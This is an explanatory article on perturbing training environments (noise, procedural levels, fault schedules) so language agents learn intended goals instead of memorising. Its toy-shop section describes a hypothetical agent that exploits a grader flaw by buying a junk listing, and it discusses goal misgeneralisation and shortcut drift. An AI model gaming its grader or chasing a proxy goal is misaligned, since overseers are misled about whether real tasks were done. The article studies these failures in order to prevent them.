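# Perturbing training environments so that language agents learn goals instead of memorising

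## Memorising an environment, using a shortcut and learning a goal

Perturbing a training environment means deliberately changing it, usually at random, so that an agent cannot succeed by relying on the environment's incidental features. Roboticists call one version of this method domain randomisation. While a simulated robot learns, they draw friction, masses, textures and sensor noise from a fixed, broad distribution, hoping that the real world falls within it. Researchers now apply the idea to language agents, which are language models that act by issuing text commands, such as searching a website or calling a piece of software. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, introduces misspelt requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions.

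The method addresses a weakness of training scores, which measure how often an agent succeeds but not how it does so. An agent with a perfect score may have memorised its training tasks, found a rule that happens to work on them, or learned the goal its designers intended.

### Agents and environments

An agent chooses actions one after another. Its environment is everything it interacts with in training: the possible states of the world, the actions available, how the world responds to them, and the reward, which is a number that scores what happened. A level is one instance of an environment, such as one maze layout or one shopping task. An episode is one attempt at a level from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode.

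The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. In the notation of *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it is a tuple

$$M = (S, A, O, R, T, \phi, p)$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $O$ the set of observations, $R$ the reward function and $p$ the distribution of starting states. The function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the dynamics, that is, the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. Dynamics are deterministic if only one next state is possible and stochastic if chance plays a part. The function $\phi$ turns a state into what the agent sees of it.

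In each round, the agent receives an observation $o_t = \phi(s_t)$ and picks an action from its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, which assigns probabilities to actions given the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$. The environment then gives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state according to $T$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t r_t]$.

"Partially observable" means the agent sees the observation $o_t$ but not the state $s_t$. For an agent that uses software tools, Zhou and colleagues include the user's real intent, the code behind every tool and the health of every service in the hidden state. The agent sees only the conversation, the tool descriptions and the outputs of its earlier calls.

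To describe many levels at once, the survey gives each level a context $c$, similar to a serial number. The context stays constant within an episode and determines everything about the level except the set of actions. Agents train on levels from one collection and are tested on levels from another. Levels or environments reserved for testing are called held-out. The generalisation gap is the drop in expected return from training levels to test levels. A gap of zero is little evidence of learning by itself, because an agent that acts at random also has no gap.

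### How language agents train

Two methods dominate the training of language agents, and they are often used in sequence. One is trajectory-SFT (supervised fine-tuning on trajectories, the recorded action sequences of a stronger agent), in which the model learns to predict each recorded action from everything before it. The procedure does not distinguish steps that mattered from incidental ones. In a comparison of training methods, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) assigns every token of such data the same weight, 1.

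In reinforcement learning the model acts for itself and the reward decides what to reinforce. The algorithm behind most of the language-agent results is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematics problems. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Attempt $i$ then gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

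The update makes the actions of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to agents by scoring whole episodes, so every action in an episode gets the same advantage.

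If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore amplifies the signal on tasks where nearly all attempts end alike, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of the method's biases. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This may be why Liu and colleagues could not get reinforcement learning started on SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where their model's success rate stayed near zero despite extensive training. They had to fine-tune the model on expert demonstrations first.

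Only rewards enter the formula. Two attempts that reach the same reward by entirely different routes get the same push.

### Four agents in one shop

A shopping task makes the point concrete. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. The agent types a search or clicks a button, and both the search engine and the page links respond deterministically. When the agent buys something, it earns

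$$r = k \, \frac{m_a + m_o + b}{n_a + n_o + 1}$$

The request names $n_a$ attributes and $n_o$ options, and the purchase matches $m_a$ of the attributes and $m_o$ of the options. The term $b$ is 1 if the price is within the buyer's limit and 0 if not, and the factor $k$ is low if the product is entirely the wrong kind. The agent never sees the list of attributes that the score uses.

Now imagine a small shop of this sort in which an agent trains on the same twenty requests, over and over. One request is for a waterproof jacket in blue, under 80 dollars. It has one attribute, one option and one price limit, so a blue waterproof jacket at 70 dollars earns 3/3, and the same jacket bought without selecting a colour earns 2/3. Give the shop two accidents. For all twenty requests, the search engine happens to list a suitable product first. And the catalogue holds a junk listing, priced at one dollar,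 that offers every option and whose text contains every product type and attribute phrase in use, while the score takes a product's attributes from its listing text. (The junk listing is an invention, though not a wild one: the builders of WebShop did mine their attribute labels from product titles and descriptions.)

Four agents can now earn full reward on every request.

The replay agent has stored one action sequence for each request, such as searching for a particular phrase, clicking a particular title, clicking "blue" and buying. It ignores the pages that come back. This is memorisation, meaning success that depends on having seen the particular level or action sequence in training.

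The first-result agent searches for the words in the request, opens the top result, clicks the option the request names and buys the item. It uses a shortcut, which is a rule that works across the training levels because of a pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

The junk-listing agent always goes straight to the one-dollar item. This is an environment-specific trick, meaning a way to get reward by exploiting a flaw in one environment or in its grader, which computes the score.

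The matching agent reads a listing, checks it against the buyer's request, and keeps looking if something is missing. It does what the buyer asked, which is the intended goal.

No amount of further training in the unchanged shop tells them apart. Three changes do:

| Change to the shop | Replay agent | First-result agent | Junk-listing agent | Matching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New requests of the same kind | fails | full reward | full reward | full reward |
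| Results in shuffled order on the page | full reward | fails | full reward | full reward |
| Score checks the product, not its listing | full reward | full reward | fails | full reward |

The replay agent still succeeds after the shuffle because it clicks a product by its title, wherever the title appears on the page. Adding a thousand new requests would not address the junk listing. A change exposes a strategy only if the strategy depends on what changed, so adding variety elsewhere does not help.

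In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the same situation in terms of nested sets of decision rules. Of all possible rules, some solve the training data, fewer also solve new data from the same source, and fewer still keep working when the source changes. Memorised solutions fail on the new data, while shortcuts fail only when the source changes. Their toy example is a network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to sort by position, and it could not have inferred from the training data that it was meant to use shape. It passes every test on new pictures made the same way, but does no better than guessing when the shapes move.

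The table treats the changes as tests, but making them during training alters what the agent learns, and the GRPO formula shows how. Suppose four of eight attempts at the jacket request take the first result and four compare listings. In the original shop, all eight earn 1 and every advantage is zero. If the page is shuffled so that the top result is a blue jacket at 60 dollars that is not waterproof, the first-result attempts earn 2/3 while the others still earn 1. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are −1 and +1, and training makes the shortcut less likely. But if all eight attempts take the first result, all earn 2/3 and the advantages are zero again. The shuffle then lowers the score without teaching the agent anything, because a perturbation can only favour a better strategy if the agent sometimes tries it.

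A shortcut earns less in the real WebShop than in the toy version. Yao and colleagues tested a fixed rule that searches for the text of the request and buys the first result without reading anything or choosing any options. It averaged 45.6 points out of 100 and earned full reward on 9.6 per cent of requests. Their results for a learned agent suggest that training can drift towards a similar shortcut. The agent averaged 59.9 after learning to imitate human shoppers. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the average to 62.4, but the agent also looked at fewer products and got more of the options wrong. Its average episode shrank from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and its score for choosing the right options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. The share of fully correct purchases went from 29.1 to 28.7 per cent, which is too small a change to mean much.

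### Proxy goals

A fifth agent's shortcut is harder to detect. Suppose that in all twenty training tasks the right product also has the most customer reviews, and the agent has learned to buy the most-reviewed product of the requested type. It still scrolls until it finds that product when the page is shuffled, and it searches again with better words when it gets new requests. It navigates the shop as well as the matching agent does, but it will buy the most-reviewed jacket even if that jacket leaks.

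Such an agent pursues a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in some new situations. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is a game agent that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, instead of to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the reward used in training the intended objective and the reward that the agent appears to maximise its behavioural objective. Under the definition in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent behaves as a maximiser of some other reward $R'$ in both the training and the test environments. A maximiser of the true reward $R$ would behave the same way only in the training environments. A distinguishing level is one in which the proxy earns clearly less than the intended goal.

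Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this failure from specification gaming, in which the designers' reward is flawed. The junk-listing agent is a case of specification gaming because its score rewards junk, whereas every reward the most-reviewed agent received in training was correct. The two failures therefore need different remedies, since a better grader stops the junk listing but doesn't change the other agent's preference for the most-reviewed option.

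Langosco and colleagues also suggest that agents tend to memorise simple action sequences when their training has too little diversity. An agent learns a proxy goal only if its training environment is varied enough to teach it real competence and the proxy stays correlated with the reward throughout that variation. On this account, adding levels can move an agent from memorising to competently pursuing the wrong goal.

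### What behaviour can show about a goal

Saying that an agent has learned the goal can be a claim about its behaviour alone, although it sounds like a claim about the agent's internals. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there. Under this definition, the agent need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it, and several goals can fit the same behaviour.

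Langosco and colleagues add a test for whether behaviour should be described as goal-directed. They compare how well two models explain an observed episode $\tau$. The first is a weighted mixture of agents that each act to maximise some reward function, which gives the episode probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The second is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, called devices, which gives it probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The result depends on the initial weights. The test should classify the replay agent as a device, at least in a changed shop where its clicks have no useful effect. The answer is less clear for the first-result agent, so the border between a shortcut and a proxy goal is not sharp.

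Even when an agent passes every test, an observer may still be unsure of its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer rewards from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) starts from the known fact that infinitely many reward functions can fit an agent's behaviour in one fixed environment. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them changes no decision. The rest arises because one environment offers the agent too few choices, and each further environment can rule out some of the remaining candidates. If the experimenter can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, a small number of well-chosen environments (it grows only logarithmically) identifies the reward as fully as possible. Only a constant reward, which makes every action equally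 good, can never be ruled out.

This is about the strongest theoretical support one could hope for in favour of varying environments, but it assumes that the agent acts optimally in each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. If the observer does not know how rational the agent is, many combinations of a reward and a planning method explain the same policy, and neither watching the agent in more environments nor preferring simple explanations settles which is right. For example, an agent that buys the first result might be a good planner that likes first results, or a poor planner trying to buy the right jacket.

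The agent's model of the world is also unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical system that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its usual patients. It then treats patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two causal models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well but imply opposite treatments for the new patients, and an observer cannot tell which model the system uses. Bellot et al. also prove when an observer can rule out a decision. Loosely, this is easier the more common the new condition was in training, which is a modest argument for making unusual conditions common. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of world model and goal.

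In practice, an agent can pass several perturbation tests and still be drawn to something other than its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grid mazes to a goal square. They found no significant difference in performance when they mirrored, rotated or transposed the mazes, or swapped the start and goal. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of episodes, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. It still reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, so the key distracted it only slightly.

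Arghal and colleagues also look inside the model for evidence of its goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds technical and conceptual problems with both this approach and the behavioural one, including the shared assumption that one can list an agent's possible goals in advance. For training, a modest definition is more usable, in which an agent has learned the intended goal to the extent that its behaviour stays consistent with that goal under changes that would make memorisation or a shortcut fail. The resulting claim covers only the kinds of change tested.

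### Three questions about any perturbation

Perturbations differ in what changes, in how often it changes, and in whether the best course of action changes with it. Examples from the shop illustrate what can change:

| What changes | Part of the process | Example | Does the best course of action change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | $T$ | a click sometimes leads to an error page | yes, the agent must try again |
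| Level | $c$ | a new request or a new catalogue | yes |
| Hidden parameter | part of $c$ that the agent cannot see | a delivery fee that shows only at checkout | yes, once the agent has found out |
| Observation | $\phi$ | advertisements between the results | no |
| Interface | $A$ and its descriptions | the "Buy" button now reads "Purchase" | only in its wording |
| Reward | $R$ | the price limit counts double | sometimes |

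The interface is what a language agent acts through. It consists of the names and descriptions of tools and actions, the call formats, and the scaffold, which is the program that passes text between the model and its tools. It needs a separate row in the table because *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* holds the set of actions constant. That assumption suits a joystick, but it suits a language agent less well, because the agent's actions are words it may have memorised. Authors also label perturbations differently. Zhou and colleagues sort their 22 perturbations into observation, action, reward and transition, but their "reward" perturbations rewrite the advertised cost or speed of a tool in its description. The score stays the same, so in this table they are changes to the interface.

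A designer can vary part of the environment at each step, at each episode, or slowly over the whole training run. For example, an error page may appear at random after any click, a results page may be shuffled once and then stay put until the purchase, or a catalogue's prices may rise gradually over months of training. The timing affects what an agent can memorise. It can store the answers to twenty recurring levels, but it cannot store a click sequence that accounts in advance for a random error page. Change in the rules or parameters on any of these timescales is usually called nonstationarity. Domain randomisation is the narrower practice of drawing the parameters from one fixed distribution.

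What the agent has to learn depends on whether the best actions change. Liu and colleagues add small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent sees. The right actions stay the same, so the agent can learn to ignore the additions, and a replay agent, which ignores everything, would do just as well as before. If the right actions change and the agent can see why, as with a new request, it has to read before it acts. A changed reward belongs in this category only if the agent is told about it. Otherwise, according to the survey, a single policy often cannot solve all the levels. If the right actions change but the cause is hidden, as with the delivery fee, the agent must either discover it during the episode or settle on behaviour that works tolerably in every case.

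## Random dynamics: what noise in the environment's responses prevents

With stochastic dynamics, an action's result depends partly on chance. In the toy shop, a click that normally opens a product page might open an error page one time in ten. Starting each visit on a random page makes only the starting state random, and placing advertisements at random between the results changes only what the agent sees. In both cases, each click still does what it always does.

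Random advertisements do not affect the replay agent, which repeats its stored clicks. A random starting page can disrupt it once, at the beginning. Random error pages can disrupt it at any step, and it cannot detect them.

### Playing Atari without looking at the screen

A policy is called open-loop if it ignores its observations and closed-loop if it responds to them. Atari games show how well an open-loop policy can do when nothing is random. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and the emulator researchers use for training starts each game in the same state, so the same button presses always produce the same game.

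Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, exploited this with an algorithm called the Brute, which builds a tree of all the histories it has tried. Because nothing is random, a single visit measures exactly what a branch earns. The Brute replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation with different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

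Their remedy, sticky actions, makes the controls slightly unreliable. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at step $t$, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

with the stickiness $\varsigma$ set to 0.25. Consider a script of 20 moves, each different from the one before. It runs as written only if all 20 moves get through, which has probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3 per cent. What counts is the number of changes and not the length, since repeating a move that was due to be repeated anyway does no harm. A 20-step script that changes direction only four times still runs as written 32 per cent of the time.

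Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen image, with and without sticky actions. These are the average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
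| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute scores about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it loses most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores hardly change. Sticky actions can also lower a closed-loop learner's score, though. A simpler method in the same comparison, which learns from hand-designed image features, lost 18 per cent of its score on Asterix and 19 per cent on Space Invaders.

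Random starts are less effective than noise throughout the episode. Some researchers had begun each test with a random number of idle steps, or from a random point in a human player's game. After that the game is deterministic again, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. Random starts also let an agent exploit bugs that need a perfectly timed series of button presses, such as those in Q\*bert. Noise throughout the episode makes such exploits unreliable, so it can remove some environment-specific tricks as well as scripts. It would not help with the junk listing in the toy shop, which takes no timing.

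The kind of noise matters too. Replacing the agent's move with a random one could throw a careful Q\*bert player off the edge of the pyramid. With sticky actions, the player can stop pressing a direction one step early and will probably be safe. Machado and colleagues wanted noise that would make scripts fail without making the game harder, and for DQN they mostly succeeded.

### Memorised levels survive the noise

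Defeating scripts is only modestly useful, because few learning algorithms produce them. Most train a network to choose each action from the current observation, and such a network can memorise in another way. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested whether noise prevents this memorisation, or at least reveals it.

The experiments used three kinds of grid maze: an empty 9 × 9 room, a 13 × 13 room with eight obstacles, and a 13 × 13 maze of tunnels. Each contained two objects worth +1, two worth −1 and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode. An agent that had not taken the key after 200 steps lost 1. The best possible return was 2.1. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and were then tested on mazes they had not seen.

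All of them reached the best possible return in training. In the empty room, the average return on held-out mazes was −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. (These figures are for the three best image-processing networks in each group.)

In a harsher version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues flipped a coin for each object in each training maze to decide whether it was good or bad, and kept the result fixed whenever that maze came up again. No general rule could predict which objects to collect, so the agents could only learn the individual mazes. With 1,000 such mazes, they still earned 2.0 in training, compared with −0.1 on ordinary held-out mazes.

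Agents trained with sticky actions at 0.25, random starting positions, or both scored slightly better on held-out mazes. But in the empty room they could still fit the coin-flip mazes almost perfectly. Using both kinds of randomness together made it harder to memorise large numbers of mazes in the room with obstacles, but made no significant difference to memorisation in the tunnels.

Noise was not much better at detecting memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues took agents trained without noise and added it to their training mazes, agents that failed on held-out mazes still scored well. Raising the stickiness didn't help. With the definition above, even a stickiness of 0.99 lowered scores only slightly, because the move that suited the previous square usually suits the next one too. Under a variant that repeats the last *executed* move, high stickiness left every agent standing still, whether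 it had trained on 10 mazes or 10,000.

This is because a script depends only on the step number, so move 7 is "left" wherever the agent is, while a network that has memorised its mazes depends on the maze and the agent's position in it. If a sticky action pushes the agent one square off its route, the network looks up the right move for the new square, which the agent has probably visited before. The lookup table need not be very large. The empty room has at most 81 positions and 16 combinations of objects already taken, or about 1,300 states, so ten rooms have about 13,000, and the training runs lasted up to about a billion steps. Random slips during training may even help fill in the table, since they take the agent to squares it would otherwise have missed.

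Individual episodes illustrate this. An agent trained on ten tunnel mazes went straight to the rewards in one of them and corrected itself whenever a sticky action pushed it off course. But when it started from an unfamiliar corner of the same maze, it got stuck there for all 200 steps. A random start can therefore sometimes reveal failures that sticky actions miss, if it puts the agent far enough from its usual routes. But an agent trained on 1,000 coin-flip mazes handled both sticky actions and random starts, because it had learned to navigate and had memorised only which objects were worth collecting. Zhang and colleagues chose these episodes as illustrations and base their general conclusion on the averages. They recommend testing on held-out levels, even for environments that are already noisy.

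In the shop, the equivalent is an agent that has stored the right click for every page of each of its twenty requests. It can get past a random error page by storing one more entry, "go back and click again", but it fails on a new request.

### When training without noise works better

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found, in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, that it is sometimes better to train an agent without noise, even if noise will be present when the agent is used. The name comes from tennis, where a beginner might learn the strokes faster indoors than in the wind.

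They worked with 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, rebuilt as small grid games so that they could list all the states and transition probabilities. To make a noisy version they added a random number $\delta_{ij}$ to each transition probability $p_{ij}$ and rescaled:

$$T_\delta(s_i, a, s_j) = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and the $\delta_{ij}$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. Events that were impossible in the original game now happen occasionally. One agent trained in the noisy game and the other in the original, and both were tested in the noisy game. Most of the agents were simple learners that keep a table of values for each state and action, and each trained for 1,000 episodes. In several of the games, across both noise levels, the agent trained without noise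 did better.

Bono et al. looked for the cause in what the agents had explored. The agent trained without noise matched or beat the one trained with noise when both had tried similar combinations of state and action, but it tended to lose when they had explored different parts of the game.

That pattern makes sense if noise slows learning. Suppose one action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. An agent must try each about 150 times before the expected gap exceeds two standard errors. If outcomes never vary, it needs to try each only once. With a limited number of episodes, a less noisy environment can therefore produce the better policy, provided that training takes the agent to the situations noise will later put it in and that the best action in those situations is the same with or without noise. The best action can differ when, for example, the shortest route runs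 along the edge of a hole, because that route is safe on firm ground but risky on ice, where the agent might slip.

The result is weaker evidence against noise than it first appears, because the experiment compares some randomness with more randomness. The ghosts move at random even in the "noise-free" Pac-Man, so no fixed script could have won it reliably. Bono and colleagues also leave open how far their conclusions carry over from simple learners to deep networks.

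### Language agents on ice

Frozen Lake is a small grid game in which the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it as one of four environments for training language agents with reinforcement learning. A move goes in the intended direction only one time in three, and otherwise the player slides off to one side. The agent may send up to five moves in one reply, before it sees the result of any of them. A five-move reply therefore goes entirely as planned only once in 243 attempts on average, or 0.4 per cent of the time.

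Supervised fine-tuning experiments suggest that imitating recorded solutions helps much less on Frozen Lake's slippery ice than in Sokoban, a deterministic puzzle about pushing boxes. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 solutions by systematic search and trained a model to imitate them. In Sokoban, the model succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time, against 20.3 per cent for reinforcement learning. On Frozen Lake, the two methods were nearly level, at 23 and 21.8 per cent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because the games differ in other ways and no player can expect to succeed every time with ten moves on such slippery ice.

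Noise also seemed to affect which algorithm was more stable. PPO, an older alternative to GRPO, trains a second network called a critic to predict the return from each state. On Sokoban, PPO trained for longer than GRPO before its performance collapsed, but on Frozen Lake GRPO was more stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critic may predict poorly when similar positions lead to very different outcomes. However, PPO also did better on a simple gambling task with random payoffs, which complicates this explanation.

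Wang and colleagues warn that noise can also lead training to reinforce commands that succeed by luck. In one of their sample episodes, a model with 7 billion parameters gave a poor command on Frozen Lake, slipped in a helpful direction and received a high reward.

### What luck does to a GRPO update

GRPO is vulnerable to this problem because it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Suppose eight attempts at a task take identical actions, but two fail because a tool happened to be down. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.43$. The six successful attempts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two failed ones each get −1.73, even though all eight took the same actions.

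If the eight attempts were identical word for word, the pushes would cancel out, because six times 0.58 equals two times 1.73. But attempts that take the same actions usually differ in their reasoning or phrasing, so the update reinforces whatever phrases happened to appear in the lucky six. These chance effects largely average out over many groups, but they make learning slower and more erratic.

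They are also common. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calculates how often a group of eight correct attempts will contain a false contrast if the grader wrongly fails each correct attempt with probability $q$:

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^8 - q^8$$

This affects 15 per cent of such groups when the error rate is 2 per cent, and 57 per cent when it is 10 per cent.

Noise also harms training on hard tasks because it produces more groups in which every attempt fails, and the model learns nothing from those groups. An agent that succeeds one time in five fails all eight attempts in 17 per cent of groups. If random faults spoil half of its successes, that rises to 43 per cent.

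### Giving the whole group the same luck

One remedy, which Sakib calls pairing, is to give every attempt in a group the same faults. The environment draws a schedule of faults for each group and ties each fault to an event, such as the second time the agent tries to look up a particular order. Two agents that take steps in a different sequence, or word their requests differently, still meet the same fault at the same event. Because the schedule changes from group to group, the agent sees as many faults as it would without pairing and still cannot memorise them.

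To measure the benefit, Sakib splits the variance of the reward on a task into a part $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ that the schedule explains and a remainder $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$. The luck share is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

The difference between two attempts' rewards has variance $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ with separate schedules and $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ with a shared one. At a luck share of 0.35, separate schedules would require about 1.5 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision.

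However, better comparisons do not guarantee better updates. Sakib gives a counterexample with a single choice between a right and a wrong action, and a grader that wrongly fails 10 per cent of correct answers. Sharing the grader's error across a group reduces the variance of the reward differences by 9 per cent but makes the variance of the gradient, which updates the model, 2.2 times as large. A shared error removes the group's whole learning signal, whereas a separate error only weakens it.

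Sakib then trained a model with 2 billion parameters to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with thirteen tools. In one condition, each tool call had a 25 per cent chance of a fault, such as a temporary failure, a rate limit or outdated data. About three quarters of episodes had at least one fault. The luck share, which is the proportion of variation in reward due to chance, was 0.33 to 0.38 at the start of training and rose to 0.44 to 0.53 by the end.

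| Training | Success in the test with faults |
|---|---|
| No faults | 56.4% |
| Faults, separate schedule for each attempt | 61.8% |
| Faults, schedule shared within the group | 66.8% |

Sharing the schedule did better in all three pairs of training runs, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. But it missed Sakib's main preregistered criterion, which required an advantage in every pair over the whole of training, because one pair showed a tiny deficit on that measure. A similar experiment with a grader that wrongly failed 10 per cent of correct results found almost no difference, and missed its criterion too. Sharing also had a clear drawback. Just over half of the groups ended with eight equal rewards and so gave the model nothing to learn from, compared with about 13 per cent under separate schedules. Many groups that would have given a misleading training signal therefore gave none, which may or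 may not be a worthwhile exchange in other environments.

The gap between training with faults and training without them is more relevant to perturbation in general. When Sakib made the first attempt at every change to the records fail, the agents trained with faults succeeded 72.2 per cent of the time with shared schedules and 68.7 per cent with separate ones, against 56.8 per cent for those trained without faults. The fault-free figure comes from only two runs, and Sakib treats it as a rough reference. The gap is in the opposite direction to the Indoor-Training Effect, and the conditions for that effect suggest why. An agent that never meets a rate limit has no reason to learn to wait, so fault-free training leaves out the situations that matter in the test. The result is evidence that noise teaches agents to recover from faults, but it provides little evidence about memorisation, because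 all the agents trained on the same 2,000 tasks and were tested on new ones.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) varies how much noise the agent meets as training goes on. It adds ambiguous user requests and faulty tool responses on a curriculum, a schedule that normally moves from easier to harder conditions. Starting with easier conditions should reduce the number of groups in which every attempt fails. The paper reports gains on noisy benchmarks, of the kind *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides for testing agents, and also on standard ones. By contrast, in an Atari experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that Machado and colleagues reproduce, agents trained with random disturbances scored lower than memorising agents when the game was deterministic, although they coped better with noise.

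## Many levels and many environments: how much variety transfer needs

An agent that has memorised twenty mazes can cope with sticky actions but not with a new maze. Training on more mazes is the obvious remedy, and procedural generation can supply them. A designer writes rules for building levels, and a program fills in the details using a random number called a seed. Each seed produces one level, so some seeds can be kept for testing. The generalisation gap, which is the difference in performance between training and held-out levels, measures how much the agent's success depends on having seen the levels before.

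### Hand-made and generated levels

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, compared hand-made with generated levels. Their fullest comparison uses a small version of the game Zelda, where the player has to find a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. The game comes with five human-designed levels, numbered 0 to 4. The researchers wrote a generator that builds a maze and puts the key, door and monsters in random places. These are the average scores after 60 million steps of training:

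| Training levels | Human level 0 | Human level 4 | New generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Human level 0 | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Human levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated levels, full difficulty | 2.40 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| Best possible score | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agent trained on one level nearly mastered it but did worse than random play on level 4. The agent trained on generated levels got the best score on new generated levels, about half of the maximum. On human-made level 4, however, it also did worse than random play, and worse than the agent trained on only four human-made levels. Its generator could produce up to about $10^{24}$ levels for the games in the study, so a shortage of levels was not the problem.

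### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the game CoinRun to measure how the gap depends on the number of levels. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between ends the episode. Only the coin gives a reward. Eight agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth got a new level in every episode. All of them trained for 256 million steps, so they had the same amount of experience and differed only in its variety. The researchers ran everything with a small image-processing network and again with a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved:

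| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, held-out | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| No limit | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve nearly all of the training levels and two thirds of new ones. The deeper network's gap between training and new levels falls below one point at 8,000 training levels, while the small network still has a gap at 16,000. So the number of levels an agent needs depends on its network as well as the game.

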